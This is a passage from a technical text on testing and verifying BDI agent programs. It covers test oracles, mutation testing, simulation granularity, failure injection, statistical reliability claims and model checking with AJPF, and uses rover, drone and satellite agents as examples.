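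An oracle taken from the design has the same mistakes as the design. If the designer of the go-home agent never considered where the bicycle would be, code that matches the design still passes. Abushark, Thangarajah and colleagues describe a way to check a design's plans against the requirements before anyone writes code. This could catch some of these mistakes, but it could catch the one about the bicycle only if the requirements mention the bicycle.

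### Stating conditions for a module

Koeman and colleagues have the programmer write down what should happen while a module runs. A test can include a pre-condition for entering the module, a post-condition for leaving it and any number of conditions for the time in between. The last kind uses just two temporal operators, "never" and "leadsto". For the rover, such conditions might be:

```
never    it takes a mast reading  and  it believes the mast is folded

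it perceives an obstacle  leadsto  it believes there is an obstacle
```

A "never" condition fails and stops the test as soon as the forbidden state occurs. A "leadsto" condition has no deadline, so it fails only if the module or the test ends before the second state has followed the first.

Koeman and colleagues supply templates so that programmers don't have to invent conditions. For a percept that arrives in every cycle while something is true, one condition requires the agent to form a corresponding belief, and another requires it to drop that belief when the percept stops. Other templates cover goals the agent should adopt, drop or keep, and actions it should or should not take.

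They tried this on the 20 student programs, in which Winikoff had already found 82 failures by hand. Automated runs detected 72 of these and 20 that he had not recorded. The other ten of his failures appeared only when someone paused the agent while its environment kept running. An agent that moves from one room to another normally receives one percept when it leaves and another when it arrives. After a pause, it can receive both at once. An overloaded computer might delay a deployed agent in a similar way, even if nobody ever pauses it.

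The conditions also revealed 53 failures in ten more programs for the same environment and four in a program for a vacuum-cleaning robot. After repairs, all these programs met their requirements. But how many repeat runs a tester needs is still an open question, because a failure that occurs in one run may not occur in the next.

Detecting a failure does not always locate the fault. In the first set of programs, the test stopped at the faulty code for 77% of failures, but in the second set it did so for only 25%. Failures to take a required action were especially hard to trace, probably in part because a "leadsto" condition fails only at the end, long after the agent should have acted. Recording the run can help a programmer find the fault. *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents* (Koeman, 2019) describes a debugger that lets a programmer step backwards through a run, and reports that recording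 a run did not change which tests passed.

Programmers can also copy a program's mistakes into its tests. Koeman and colleagues suggest starting with conditions taken from the program's rules. For example, if the rule for putting down a block requires the agent to be in the drop zone, the test requires the agent to put the block down there. This test can reveal that another rule always runs first, but not that the programmer named the wrong zone, because the test copies the zone from the rule.

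### From a story to an executable test

Someone who knows the job but not the code can supply expected behaviour that doesn't come from the program. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2023), in *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories*, start from user stories, which state who wants what and why. In their example, a drone operator wants to assign search areas to drones so that they find victims and notify the operator. System stories then describe what the drone has to do. One of these concerns the goal of exploring an area, and it becomes a test as follows:

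1. The operator and the developers agree when an area counts as explored. They write an acceptance criterion in three parts: *given* that the drone believes it has explored more than 95% of the area, *when* it evaluates the goal, *then* the goal has succeeded.
2. A programmer writes a short method for each part. The "given" method creates a simulated drone and sets its belief about the explored share. The "when" method asks the goal whether it has succeeded, and the "then" method compares the answer with "true".
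3. Cucumber, a widely used testing tool, matches each line of the criterion to its method and runs them in order.
4. The programmer writes the goal in SARL, an agent language that compiles to Java, and repeats the test until it passes.

If a test fails, the report highlights the line of the story that failed. When Rodriguez and colleagues removed the instruction that starts the search for victims, the report highlighted the line that required it. The operator could read such a report without knowing SARL.

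But the operator cannot see whether the methods correctly implement the story. In the published example, the story requires more than 95% of the area to be explored, but the "given" method sets the belief to exactly 95% and the program accepts 95% or more. The test therefore passes even though exactly 95% does not meet the story's requirement. This hardly matters for the drone, but a similar error could matter for the rover's minimum distance from a drum.

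In an earlier study, *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) avoid the hand-written methods by turning acceptance criteria directly into queries on a log of what each agent perceived, believed and chose. They used a bushfire simulator in which BDI agents represent residents deciding whether to evacuate. The simulator is part of a system that emergency services were trialling.

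The researchers worked with the simulator's developer to write three stories containing nine criteria, then checked 40 agents against them. The criteria applied 7,462 times, and the agents failed to meet them six times. In all six cases, the simulation had ended before the resident could start to evacuate, and a longer run removed the failures. The researchers then planted 35 errors in the logs, and the tool found all of them.

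The study shows that the tool can find a few suspicious cases in a large log. The study is weak evidence that stories reveal unknown faults, because none of the six failures was a previously unknown fault. The simulator had already satisfied the experts, and the team worked out the criteria from the finished program. The criteria also describe one agent at a time, so they would miss a fault in how two residents coordinate.

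The bushfire tool handles untested criteria better than Koeman and colleagues' framework. Suppose a criterion states what a resident does on seeing embers, but no resident sees any. The tool reports a "weak failure", so the tester knows to add a situation or correct the criterion. In Koeman and colleagues' framework, a "leadsto" condition passes if its first part never occurs, so a tester should count how often each condition applied.

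| Source of the expected behaviour | Evaluation | What the oracle cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Design model (Padgham and colleagues) | 14 systems, over 400 issues, over 70% of them real | Whether the design is right |
| Conditions on modules (Koeman and colleagues) | 20 student programs, 92 failures detected automatically | Anything the agent has no belief, goal, percept or action for |
| Stories checked against logs (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) | 40 simulated residents, six false alarms, all 35 planted errors found | Behaviour that no story describes |
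| Stories turned into tests (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) | One demonstration program, 92% of deliberate changes detected | Mistakes in translating the story |

None of these evaluations used an agent that controls physical equipment. The methods can be used together, however. A project could use the design for routine checks and write stories for the behaviour its operators care about most.

### Altering the program to check the tests

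A program can pass its tests because the tests are weak. Mutation testing checks for this by making many copies of the program, each with one small change, and running the tests on every copy. If a test gives a different result for a changed copy, called a mutant, than for the original, the tests have "killed" that mutant. A surviving mutant may mean that a test is missing.

Some surviving mutants are harmless because they behave the same as the original program. For example, if a drone's program sets a negative coordinate to zero, changing the check from "less than zero" to "zero or less" makes no difference. Someone has to inspect the survivors to find these equivalent mutants, which takes time.

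The method assumes that programmers' real mistakes resemble small slips and that tests which find simple faults also find complicated ones. The student programs give the first assumption some support. Of the 36 that Winikoff analysed in detail, three quarters needed six or fewer small changes, although he had excluded five that needed more than ten.

In the drone example, a surviving mutant revealed a missing test criterion. PITest, a mutation tool for Java, replaced the condition for having explored an area with "true", so the drone would consider any area explored. The mutant survived because the only criterion covered a drone that had finished exploring. Rodriguez and colleagues killed it by adding a second criterion, that the goal has not succeeded when less than 95% of the area is explored.

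The test suite ran 87% of the program's lines and killed 92% of all mutants, or 95% of those in code that the tests reached. These are good scores, but PITest alters the Java code that SARL generates, not the agent program. For example, it can't easily change the order in which the agent considers its plans, which is one of the changes a BDI tester most needs to try.

Mutation operators, the rules for making changes, therefore have to suit the agent language. The designers of an early set for AgentSpeak, the abstract language that Jason implements, applied the guidewords of HAZOP to the language's grammar. HAZOP is a hazard analysis method in which analysts consider what would happen if, for instance, something were missing or reversed. Huang and colleagues built on this set for Jason. Thirteen of their operators change an agent's structure, for instance by deleting a plan, swapping two steps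 or sending a message to the wrong agent. Another 11 change the logic and arithmetic inside conditions.

Huang (2016), in *Mutation for Multi-Agent Systems*, introduces AgentSpeak with a fighting agent that has two plans:

```
+!fight : can_fight <- attack; !fight.
+opponent_down : true <- -can_fight.
```

The first plan handles the goal "fight". If the agent believes it can fight, it attacks and posts the goal again. The second removes that belief once the opponent is down. One operator deletes a plan's context condition, which turns the first line into this:

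```
+!fight : true <- attack; !fight.
```

The altered agent keeps attacking an opponent who is already down. A test that ends while the opponent is still standing can't distinguish the two versions, even if it runs every step of the first plan. A test has to put the opponent down and then check that the attacks stop to kill the mutant.

GOAL has its own set of mutation operators because its rules have no trigger and can run again in every cycle while their condition holds. For example, a rule might make the block-carrying agent adopt a delivery goal if it sees a block and has no such goal yet. A mutant that doesn't check for an existing goal could adopt another delivery goal for each block the agent sees. The template for duplicate goals would detect this.

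### A suite that met its coverage criteria

In the Jason study mentioned earlier, Huang and colleagues tested a robot that sweeps a grid row by row. When the robot finds garbage, it carries the garbage to an incinerator, returns to the same spot and continues sweeping. The program had three beliefs, one initial goal and nine plans. They wrote ten tests that together met three criteria, which covered context conditions, paths through plans and paths through the steps inside plans. They then applied their 13 structural operators.

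Several mutants survived. Many of these were equivalent to the original by the study's measure, which was whether any garbage remained when time ran out, but one had a real fault. The original robot remembers only the last place where it found garbage, while the mutant also kept the earlier ones. On its way back from the incinerator, it stopped at any of these places it crossed and resumed its slow sweep there, so it could run out of time before collecting all the garbage.

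None of the ten tests put a square that had held garbage on the robot's return route. Huang and colleagues designed an eleventh that did. They placed one piece of garbage on a shortest route between the incinerator and a second piece, which was in a different row and which the robot would find later. The criteria did not require this test because they concern the plans, while the fault depends on the layout of the grid.

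The measure of success limits what mutation testing can reveal. Huang and colleagues gave each run just enough time for the original robot to finish, so a much slower mutant would leave garbage behind and be detected. But a mutant that misbehaved and still collected everything in time would count as equivalent. If battery charge matters, for example, the oracle has to check it, or the mutation score will be too high.

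### Altering the language instead

Semantic mutation leaves the program unchanged and alters how the interpreter runs it, to imitate what happens when a programmer misunderstands the language or moves the program to a different platform. The Daimler team had that kind of problem when the same model behaved differently on its new platform. *Semantic Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang and Alexander, 2015) proposes such changes for Jason, GOAL and 2APL, and tries nine of them on two Jason examples. One change makes Jason select every applicable plan instead of only the first. With this change, a beer-serving robot in the first example warns its owner twice about drinking, but only if the owner reaches the limit just as the fridge runs out. Across the two examples, eight altered interpretations changed the behaviour in ways that could matter, and 142 randomly generated tests detected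 five of them. The method takes little computation because each change produces a single mutant for the whole program. If a good test suite detects no difference, that is some evidence that the program would still work if a new version of the platform made the same change.

### Why passed parts do not make a tested whole

The tester sets up the starting situation for a unit test, but in the complete agent that situation results from earlier plans. A test of the bicycle plan would naturally begin with the agent next to its bicycle. But if all three go-home plans stay applicable, the agent can start that plan after 41 different histories. Either nothing has failed, or the train or bus plan has failed at one of its four steps, or both plans have failed, in either order. The unit test covers one of these histories, and in most of the others the bicycle is somewhere else.

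Tests of individual plans can miss the rover's folded mast in the same way. A test of the side-passage plan checks only that the rover arrives, and a test of the mast-sensor plan starts with the mast up, so both pass. Stubs make the fault harder to find, because a stub for the side-passage plan returns success without folding the mast.

Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing outside the agent changes during a unit test, so they count a plan that does not complete as faulty. This is sensible when the tester controls the agent's surroundings, but in service a correct plan may fail because, for example, a train is late.

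One remedy is to write down what each part assumes. For example, the module that takes readings could have the pre-condition that the mast is up. The developer can leave this check on while the whole agent runs, so that it fails whenever another plan has folded the mast. But Koeman and colleagues' conditions can refer only to what the agent represents. If the programmer never gave the rover a belief about its mast, the check must get the mast's position from a sensor or a simulator.

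Another approach is to test parts in pairs. For plans that serve the same goal, the tester makes one plan fail at each of its steps and then starts another plan from wherever the agent has ended up. The go-home agent needs 18 such tests, and several would reveal that the bicycle is still at the office. For consecutive sub-goals, the tester runs every plan for the second after every plan for the first. The rover needs only four of these tests, one of which combines the side passage with the mast sensor.

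Testing pairs is feasible because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of plans, whereas the number of paths can multiply with each added layer of goals. These tests miss faults that need two earlier failures or begin in a distant branch of the tree, as well as interference from another intention that changes the agent's beliefs halfway through a plan. To rely on the 250 unit tests, a developer would have to show that the rest of the agent can start each part only in situations equivalent to those tested, and the unit tests provide no evidence of this.

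## Testing the whole agent by simulation, search and sampling

Tests of the whole agent show how one plan affects the next, which unit tests leave out. But each run follows only one path, so the tester has to choose carefully where to run the agent and which situations to try.

### Running the same agent in a simulator

Simulation lets a developer crash a simulated drone a thousand times at little cost. However, most simulators have their own, simpler kind of agent, so developers often rewrite a BDI program for the simulator and maintain two versions. Tests of the rewritten version can miss faults in the deployed version.

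Baiardi and colleagues avoid this by joining JaKtA, a BDI framework, to Alchemist, a general-purpose simulator. The same agent code runs in the simulator and in deployment because it deals with the outside world only through a fixed interface for time, random numbers, messages, percepts and actions. For example, a plan that waits ten seconds must request the delay through the interface instead of using the computer's clock, because simulated time runs at a different speed. The simulator also supplies the random numbers, so a developer can replay a failed run exactly by reusing its random seed.

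The developer still has to model the agent's surroundings, including details such as where the go-home agent left its bicycle.

### How finely to divide the reasoning cycle

Alchemist is a discrete event simulator, in which simulated time jumps from one event to the next. The developer has to decide how much of an agent's cycle of sensing, deliberating and acting to put in a single event. Nothing else can happen during an event, so large events rule out some sequences that could occur in deployment.

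| What one event contains | What the simulation leaves out |
|---|---|
| A full cycle of every agent | Agents running at different speeds |
| A full cycle of one agent | Changes in the surroundings while an agent deliberates |
| One phase of one agent's cycle | Changes during a phase |

Jason's built-in simulation mode uses the first, coarsest division. A fourth option gives every internal step, such as a belief update, its own event. Baiardi and colleagues consider this option useful for checking the interpreter, but an outside observer would see the same agent behaviour as with one event per phase.

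They compared the three divisions in the table on 16 simulated drones that had to stay in a circle around a moving leader. Each follower calculated its place from the leader's messages. They ran each setting 100 times from different starting positions and measured how far the followers were from their ideal places.

The followers kept the formation well with the coarsest division, and also with one event per agent cycle if all the agents ran at the same steady rate. With one event per phase, the drones lost the formation at one cycle per second and needed two to keep it. A developer who had used either of the coarser divisions could have approved a program that failed under more realistic timing. When the agents' rates varied, using one event per cycle also showed errors, but at low rates it still made the program look better than it was.

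The experiment shows that a coarse division can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Baiardi and colleagues deliberately wrote a simple drone program that relied on close synchronisation, and they chose the delays between phases instead of measuring them on drones. The minimum of two cycles per second therefore applies only to their model.

They also ran the same code outside the simulator, as parallel threads on a desktop computer, again with software standing in for the drones. The followers still failed to settle into formation, which supports the finer division. But the threads ran as fast as the processor allowed, presumably well above two cycles per second, so the simulator's prediction that two would be enough seems to have been wrong.

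### Searching for hard cases

Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) describe a good test scenario as one that makes the system break a requirement. Random scenarios may seldom do this, but an evolutionary search uses the results of earlier tests to construct harder ones. Several research groups have used it to test software that keeps cars in their lane.

Nguyen and colleagues applied evolutionary testing to autonomous agents in 2009. Their example was a cleaning agent, and each test was a layout of the area it had to clean. They based the scores on qualities that the agent's owners would care about, and the search produced more demanding layouts than random generation did. For the rover in the nuclear waste store, a similar search could work like this:

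1. Encode each test as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of 20 drums. Start with 50 random layouts.
2. Run the rover in each layout and record its smallest distance from any drum. A smaller distance means a harder test.
3. Keep the hardest layouts and combine them in pairs, for instance by taking ten drum positions from one and ten from the other. Then move a drum or two at random.
4. Test the new layouts and repeat. Forty rounds of 50 layouts take 2,000 runs.

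The tester can also encode which actions fail, and score a test by how many plans fail before the top goal succeeds or fails. This directs the search towards sequences of failures that seldom occur in ordinary runs.

A search needs a score that improves as the tests get closer to a fault. Distance from a drum works well as a score because a near miss is a step towards a collision. With the rover's folded mast, the reading is taken from either the right height or the wrong one, so the score doesn't improve gradually as the tests approach the fault. The search is then little better than random testing, unless the tester already suspects the mast and scores its position.

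Another way to reach rare situations is to model the people around the system. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, used BDI agents to generate tests for a robot that hands table legs to a person. One agent played the person, who might ask for up to four legs, look away or get bored. They compared these tests with random ones and with tests from a model checker, a tool that explores every state of a model. Each method supplied 160 simulated runs, and the table shows how many broke each requirement:

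| Requirement | Random | Model checker | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Don't release the leg if the person isn't ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

The random tests never produced a run in which the person asked for four legs and was ready to take at least one, while each of the other methods produced 24. Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the BDI tests were the most effective at finding violations, because only they found violations of the third requirement. Those violations occurred in just two of 160 runs, which is weak support for the conclusion, and the random tests were by far the best at exposing the closing hand. A tester with 480 runs would have done better to divide them among the three methods than to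 use them all on one.

### How often a random run ends in failure

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how often random runs of their uniform trees would end with the top goal failing. Write *a* for the chance that an action fails and q for the chance that a plan or goal fails. As before, each goal has *j* plans, each non-leaf plan has *k* sub-goals, and *l* is the number of actions at each point in a plan:

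```
leaf plan:                    q(plan) = 1 − (1 − a)^l
any other plan:               q(plan) = 1 − (1 − a)^(l × (k + 1)) × (1 − q(goal))^k

goal, no failure handling:    q(goal) = q(plan)
goal, with failure handling:  q(goal) = q(plan)^j
```

The second line multiplies the chances that a plan's actions and sub-goals succeed and subtracts the product from 1. The last line multiplies the chances that each of a goal's plans fails. For the 91-goal tree (*j* = *k* = *d* = 3, *l* = 1), a 1% chance of failure for each action gives these results:

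| Layer, from the bottom | Plan fails, with failure handling | Goal fails, with failure handling | Goal fails, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.94% | 0.0061% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 3.96% | 0.0062% | 22% |

Without failure handling, any failed action ends the run, so a plan's risk of failure grows with every layer. Failure handling makes sub-goals almost never fail, so the risk comes almost entirely from the plan's own four actions and hardly changes from layer to layer.

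The top goal therefore fails in about one run in 16,000. A tester would need about 48,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once, although more than 10¹⁰⁷ paths end that way. At least one action fails in 22% of random runs, so they do exercise failure handling, but they rarely include several failed plans for the same goal.

As in the earlier 5% example, the top goal fails far more often if the agent can run out of applicable plans. If the chance of this is 1% at each choice, the top goal fails in 1.1% of runs, mostly because the agent finds no applicable plan for it at the start.

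The formulas also assume that actions fail independently. If a radio fault made every action fail in one run out of 1,000, that fault alone would make the top goal fail 16 times as often as the formulas predict.

### Making actions fail on purpose

Failure injection reaches the rare paths more quickly by making actions fail deliberately. The same formulas show how much it helps with the 91-goal tree:

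| Chance that an action fails | Runs with at least one failed action | Runs in which the top goal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 0.0062% |
| 5% | 72% | 0.81% |
| 10% | 93% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 52% |

At 20%, the agent would run out of options in about 50 of a hundred runs. The tester can see whether it then stops safely, tells someone or blocks the aisle.

An interface like the one in JaKtA is a convenient place to inject failures because the agent's code doesn't have to change. Baiardi and colleagues suggest simulating lost and delayed messages there. A tester could also withhold a percept or change the facts behind a belief halfway through a plan, for example by starting the rain after the agent has chosen its bicycle.

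An injected failure should leave the environment in the same state as a real failure would. If a stub reported that the walk to the station had failed but did not move the agent, the test would not reveal the misplaced bicycle.

With a fixed random seed, the tester can also explore failures more systematically, by recording one successful run and then repeating it with a different action failing each time. A failure-free run of the 91-goal tree has 25 actions, so making each action fail in turn takes another 25 runs. The tester can then add a second failure to each of those runs.

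Runs with injected failures do not directly show how often the agent will go wrong in service. Statisticians can correct for this by giving less weight to runs that injection made more common, but they need to know how often those failures really occur, and for a new system they may have to guess.

### What a series of correct runs proves

A tester can estimate how often an agent will misbehave by running it under conditions sampled at random from those it will meet in service. The tester uses the oracle, rather than the agent's own report of success, to judge whether each run was correct.

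Suppose each run has a probability *p* of incorrect behaviour. The chance that *n* independent runs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough runs that an agent with a rate of *p* would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

```
(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)
```

The inequality changes direction in the second line because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. At 95% confidence, *n* is roughly 3/*p*:

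| Claimed limit on the rate of incorrect runs | Correct runs needed | Time at one run a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

The number of paths does not appear in the formula, so the same 2,995 runs support the same claim for an agent with 165 paths as for one with 10¹⁰⁷. This is the best answer to the argument that whole-agent testing is hopeless, but it supports only the claim that incorrect paths are rare in use, not that every path is correct.

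Whether a rare failure is acceptable depends on its consequences. Suppose the 91-goal agent behaves dangerously every time its top goal fails, and correctly otherwise. It would have about an 83% chance of passing all 2,995 random runs, and the claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 is incorrect would be true. But a fleet of these agents that made 1,000 runs a day would still behave dangerously about once every 16 days.

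The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that this agent has a 95% chance of being better than that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with what the assessor believed beforehand. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

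### When the calculation fails

The runs have to be independent. 3,000 simulated runs with the same seed are a single test repeated 3,000 times. Runs are also dependent if the agent keeps its beliefs from one run to the next, or if every run takes place in the same simulated week of good weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Their methods include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation.

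The situations must also occur as often in the tests as they will in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. The hard cases from an evolutionary search therefore can't count towards the 2,995 runs. For an agent in an open environment, the right frequencies may be unknown. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds the clearest successes in places such as closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can set tight limits on what the system will meet. It also warns that simplified models leave doubt about how well the evidence applies to deployment.

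The results hold only if the software does not change during or after the sample. If run 2,000 reveals a fault and the developer repairs it, the earlier runs tested a different program, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Restarting the count from zero discards the evidence that the program had a fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a more cautious rule by Littlewood and Wright, which counts the failure and assumes that the repair made no difference. By the classical calculation, a claim of one in 1,000 needs about 4,700 runs if one of them fails and 6,300 if two do. This is a good reason to do the search and failure injection first, while the developer is still changing the program, and to save the random sample for the version that will go into service.

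Finally, the oracle has to recognise incorrect behaviour. If it misses half of the incorrect runs, 2,995 apparently correct runs support a limit of only about one incorrect run in 500. If it can't recognise a certain fault at all, such as a radiation reading from the wrong height, the sample provides no evidence of how often that fault occurs.

### Very low failure rates

For the most dangerous systems, even a million runs may be too few. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that failure rate, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

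Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

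Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that a tester can run quickly. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so running its tests faster would save little time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it against the same one-in-a-billion requirement would take only 16 days. They consider this optimistic, because slow systems usually need more computing for each input and someone also has to check the answers.

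Many BDI agents could benefit from this exception. Suppose the rover makes ten patrols a day and a simulator completes one in a second. Three million patrols would take about 820 years in the store but 35 days on one computer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very large test runs feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are trustworthy, which more runs cannot settle.

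They also reject the common reading that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in every case. Where it is possible, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

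Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect would rather abandon such figures for design faults, because they think the figures are unattainable and invite self-deception. Their objection is reasonable for a claim of one in a billion but weaker for a claim of one in 1,000, which a developer can test in two days and a regulator can check by repeating the runs with new seeds.

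## Proving properties of an agent by model checking

A model checker can cover many paths without running each one as a test, because paths that leave the agent and its surroundings in the same state can continue in the same ways. At every choice, the model checker follows one option and stores the others. When it reaches a state it has already visited, it goes back to one of the stored options.

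The 21-goal tree shows how much this can save. A bottom goal has four positions, because the agent can be about to try either of the goal's two plans, first or after the other has failed. A plan one layer up has three actions and two such goals, or 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 positions, so the goal it serves has 4 × 11 = 44. The same calculation gives 3 + 2 × 44 = 91 positions for each top plan and 4 × 91 = 364 for the top goal. All 24.6 trillion paths run through these 364 positions.

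That count assumes that the agent's actions change nothing else. If they can also change ten independent yes/no facts, such as whether a mast is folded, there may be up to 373,000 states. With 30 such facts, there may be up to 390 billion. This growth is called state explosion, and it is the main limit on model checking.

The developer gives the checker a property, and the checker searches for a run that violates it. If it finds one, it reports that run as a counterexample the developer can follow step by step. If it explores every reachable state without finding one, the property holds on every path of the model, including the failure paths that random tests almost never reach. The checker can check even a program with infinitely many paths if the program's states recur.

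### Running the agent inside the checker

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for BDI programs. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a special virtual machine that can return to earlier choices. AJPF runs a BDI interpreter loaded with the agent's plans on this machine. The 2011 version had interpreters for Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, and for GOAL and two others, but the one for Jason's language was unfinished.

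As Luckcuck and colleagues point out, AJPF checks the program code that the agent will run in operation, and it does so beforehand, so the agent runs no slower. A check works like this:

1. The interpreter completes one reasoning cycle. AJPF then tests the property and compares the state with earlier ones, ignoring data such as counters that don't affect behaviour.
2. When the agent asks what it perceives, a stand-in for the outside world picks an answer at random. Java PathFinder treats the random choice as a branch and explores every possible answer.
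3. AJPF continues until it finds a violation or has no unexplored branches left.

The properties can refer to what the agent believes and intends as well as what it does:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(x) | The agent believes x |
| G(x) | The agent has the goal x |
| I(x) | The agent has the goal x and has selected a plan for it |
| A(x) | The last action to change the environment was the agent's action x |
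| P(x) | x is true in the environment model |
| □ | At every moment from now on |
| ◇ | Now or at some later moment |

### From an English requirement to a result

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply AJPF to a Gwendolen robot that searches collapsed buildings. The robot visits the squares of a grid until it senses a survivor or has checked them all. One requirement is that if the robot believes it can leave, it must believe either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. As a formula, this is:

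```
□ ( B(can_leave) ⇒ ( B(found) ∨ B(area_empty) ) )
```

The arrow means "implies" and ∨ means "or". The only percept that matters is whether the robot sees a human, so the environment model supplies "yes" or "no" each time the robot checks. AJPF looked for a state in which the robot believed it could leave but believed neither of the other two things, and found none, so the property holds.

The published program uses the name "leave" for this belief, while the formula uses "can_leave". The difference is probably a simplification for readers, but in a real check it would make the result worthless. If the program never forms a belief called "can_leave", the formula is true however early the robot leaves. A developer can guard against this by also checking the property that the robot never believes "can_leave", which should fail with a counterexample.

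### From the agent's beliefs to the world

The result above doesn't show that the robot will find anyone. To prove that it will, the researchers first used AJPF to show that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square of a 3 × 3 grid. They then added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when they share a square, its beliefs about its own position are correct, and the human stays still. From the AJPF result and these assumptions, a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from logical statements) proved that the robot eventually finds the human. If the human can move, the proof fails because the two might keep missing each other.

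Checking the agent's decisions separately from the rest of the robot makes the task manageable. A model of the whole robot would need continuous quantities such as speed and fuel pressure, which have infinitely many possible values. The agent itself deals with a few discrete beliefs, such as "a thruster is broken", so the checker can try every combination. The guarantee is weaker as a result. Dennis and colleagues prove only that the agent never chooses something it believes to be unsafe, so something unsafe could still happen.

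They use the same division for a car's cruise control. AJPF proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Other researchers had already proved mathematically what distance is safe. The two results can be combined only if the software that calculates the distance, which neither proof covers, is correct.

The developer of the go-home agent might prove by model checking that the agent gets home on any evening that stays dry, assuming that cycling succeeds whenever the bicycle plan is applicable. The proof would be valid, but the assumption is false when the bicycle is still at the office. Model checking would not reveal this fault, though a reviewer who saw the assumption written down might ask where the bicycle is.

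### A satellite agent that had already passed its tests

The main case study in the same paper is a Gwendolen agent that moves a satellite into position in a formation. The satellite has thrusters in the x, y and z directions, and each has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The agent's program is short, though its printed listing has at least 58 lines.

The developers had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent broke hardware at chosen moments, and on a physical test rig, where they could push the satellites off course. They then checked it with AJPF on a MacBook with 8 GB of memory. They also checked a leader agent that assigns positions to four satellites:

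| What can happen | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thruster breaks | If planning and movement succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The x thruster may break | The same, if switching fuel lines also works and no break forces the agent to abort | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any thruster may break | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |
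| The leader changes the formation | If all four satellites respond, a square formation is eventually followed by a line | 3,333 | 65 minutes |

The analysis exposed situations that the tests had missed. In one, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired broke again. The developers added plans for these cases. The gremlin could probably have produced both situations, but someone would have had to think of them first. The paper doesn't report how many tests the developers had run, so it is hard to know whether a longer test campaign would have exposed them too.

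The proofs also have gaps. The second property could not be checked with all three thrusters liable to break, because the search became too large to finish in reasonable time. The formation checks excluded thruster failures and corrupted or malicious messages.

Each assumption in these proofs needs evidence from elsewhere:

| Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The planning software always returns a route | Tests or a separate proof of that software |
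| Following the route brings the satellite to its position | Control theory and trials on the rig |
| Switching fuel lines clears the fault | Hardware tests |
| The satellite is in position whenever the agent believes it is | Sensor tests |
| Percepts change only when the agent acts | Timing tests on the computer that will run the agent |

The last assumption is that reasoning is instantaneous, which keeps the number of states down. It deserves particular attention because the simulated drones described earlier appeared to hold their formation well when nothing could change during a reasoning cycle, but lost it under more realistic timing.

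### How large a program can be

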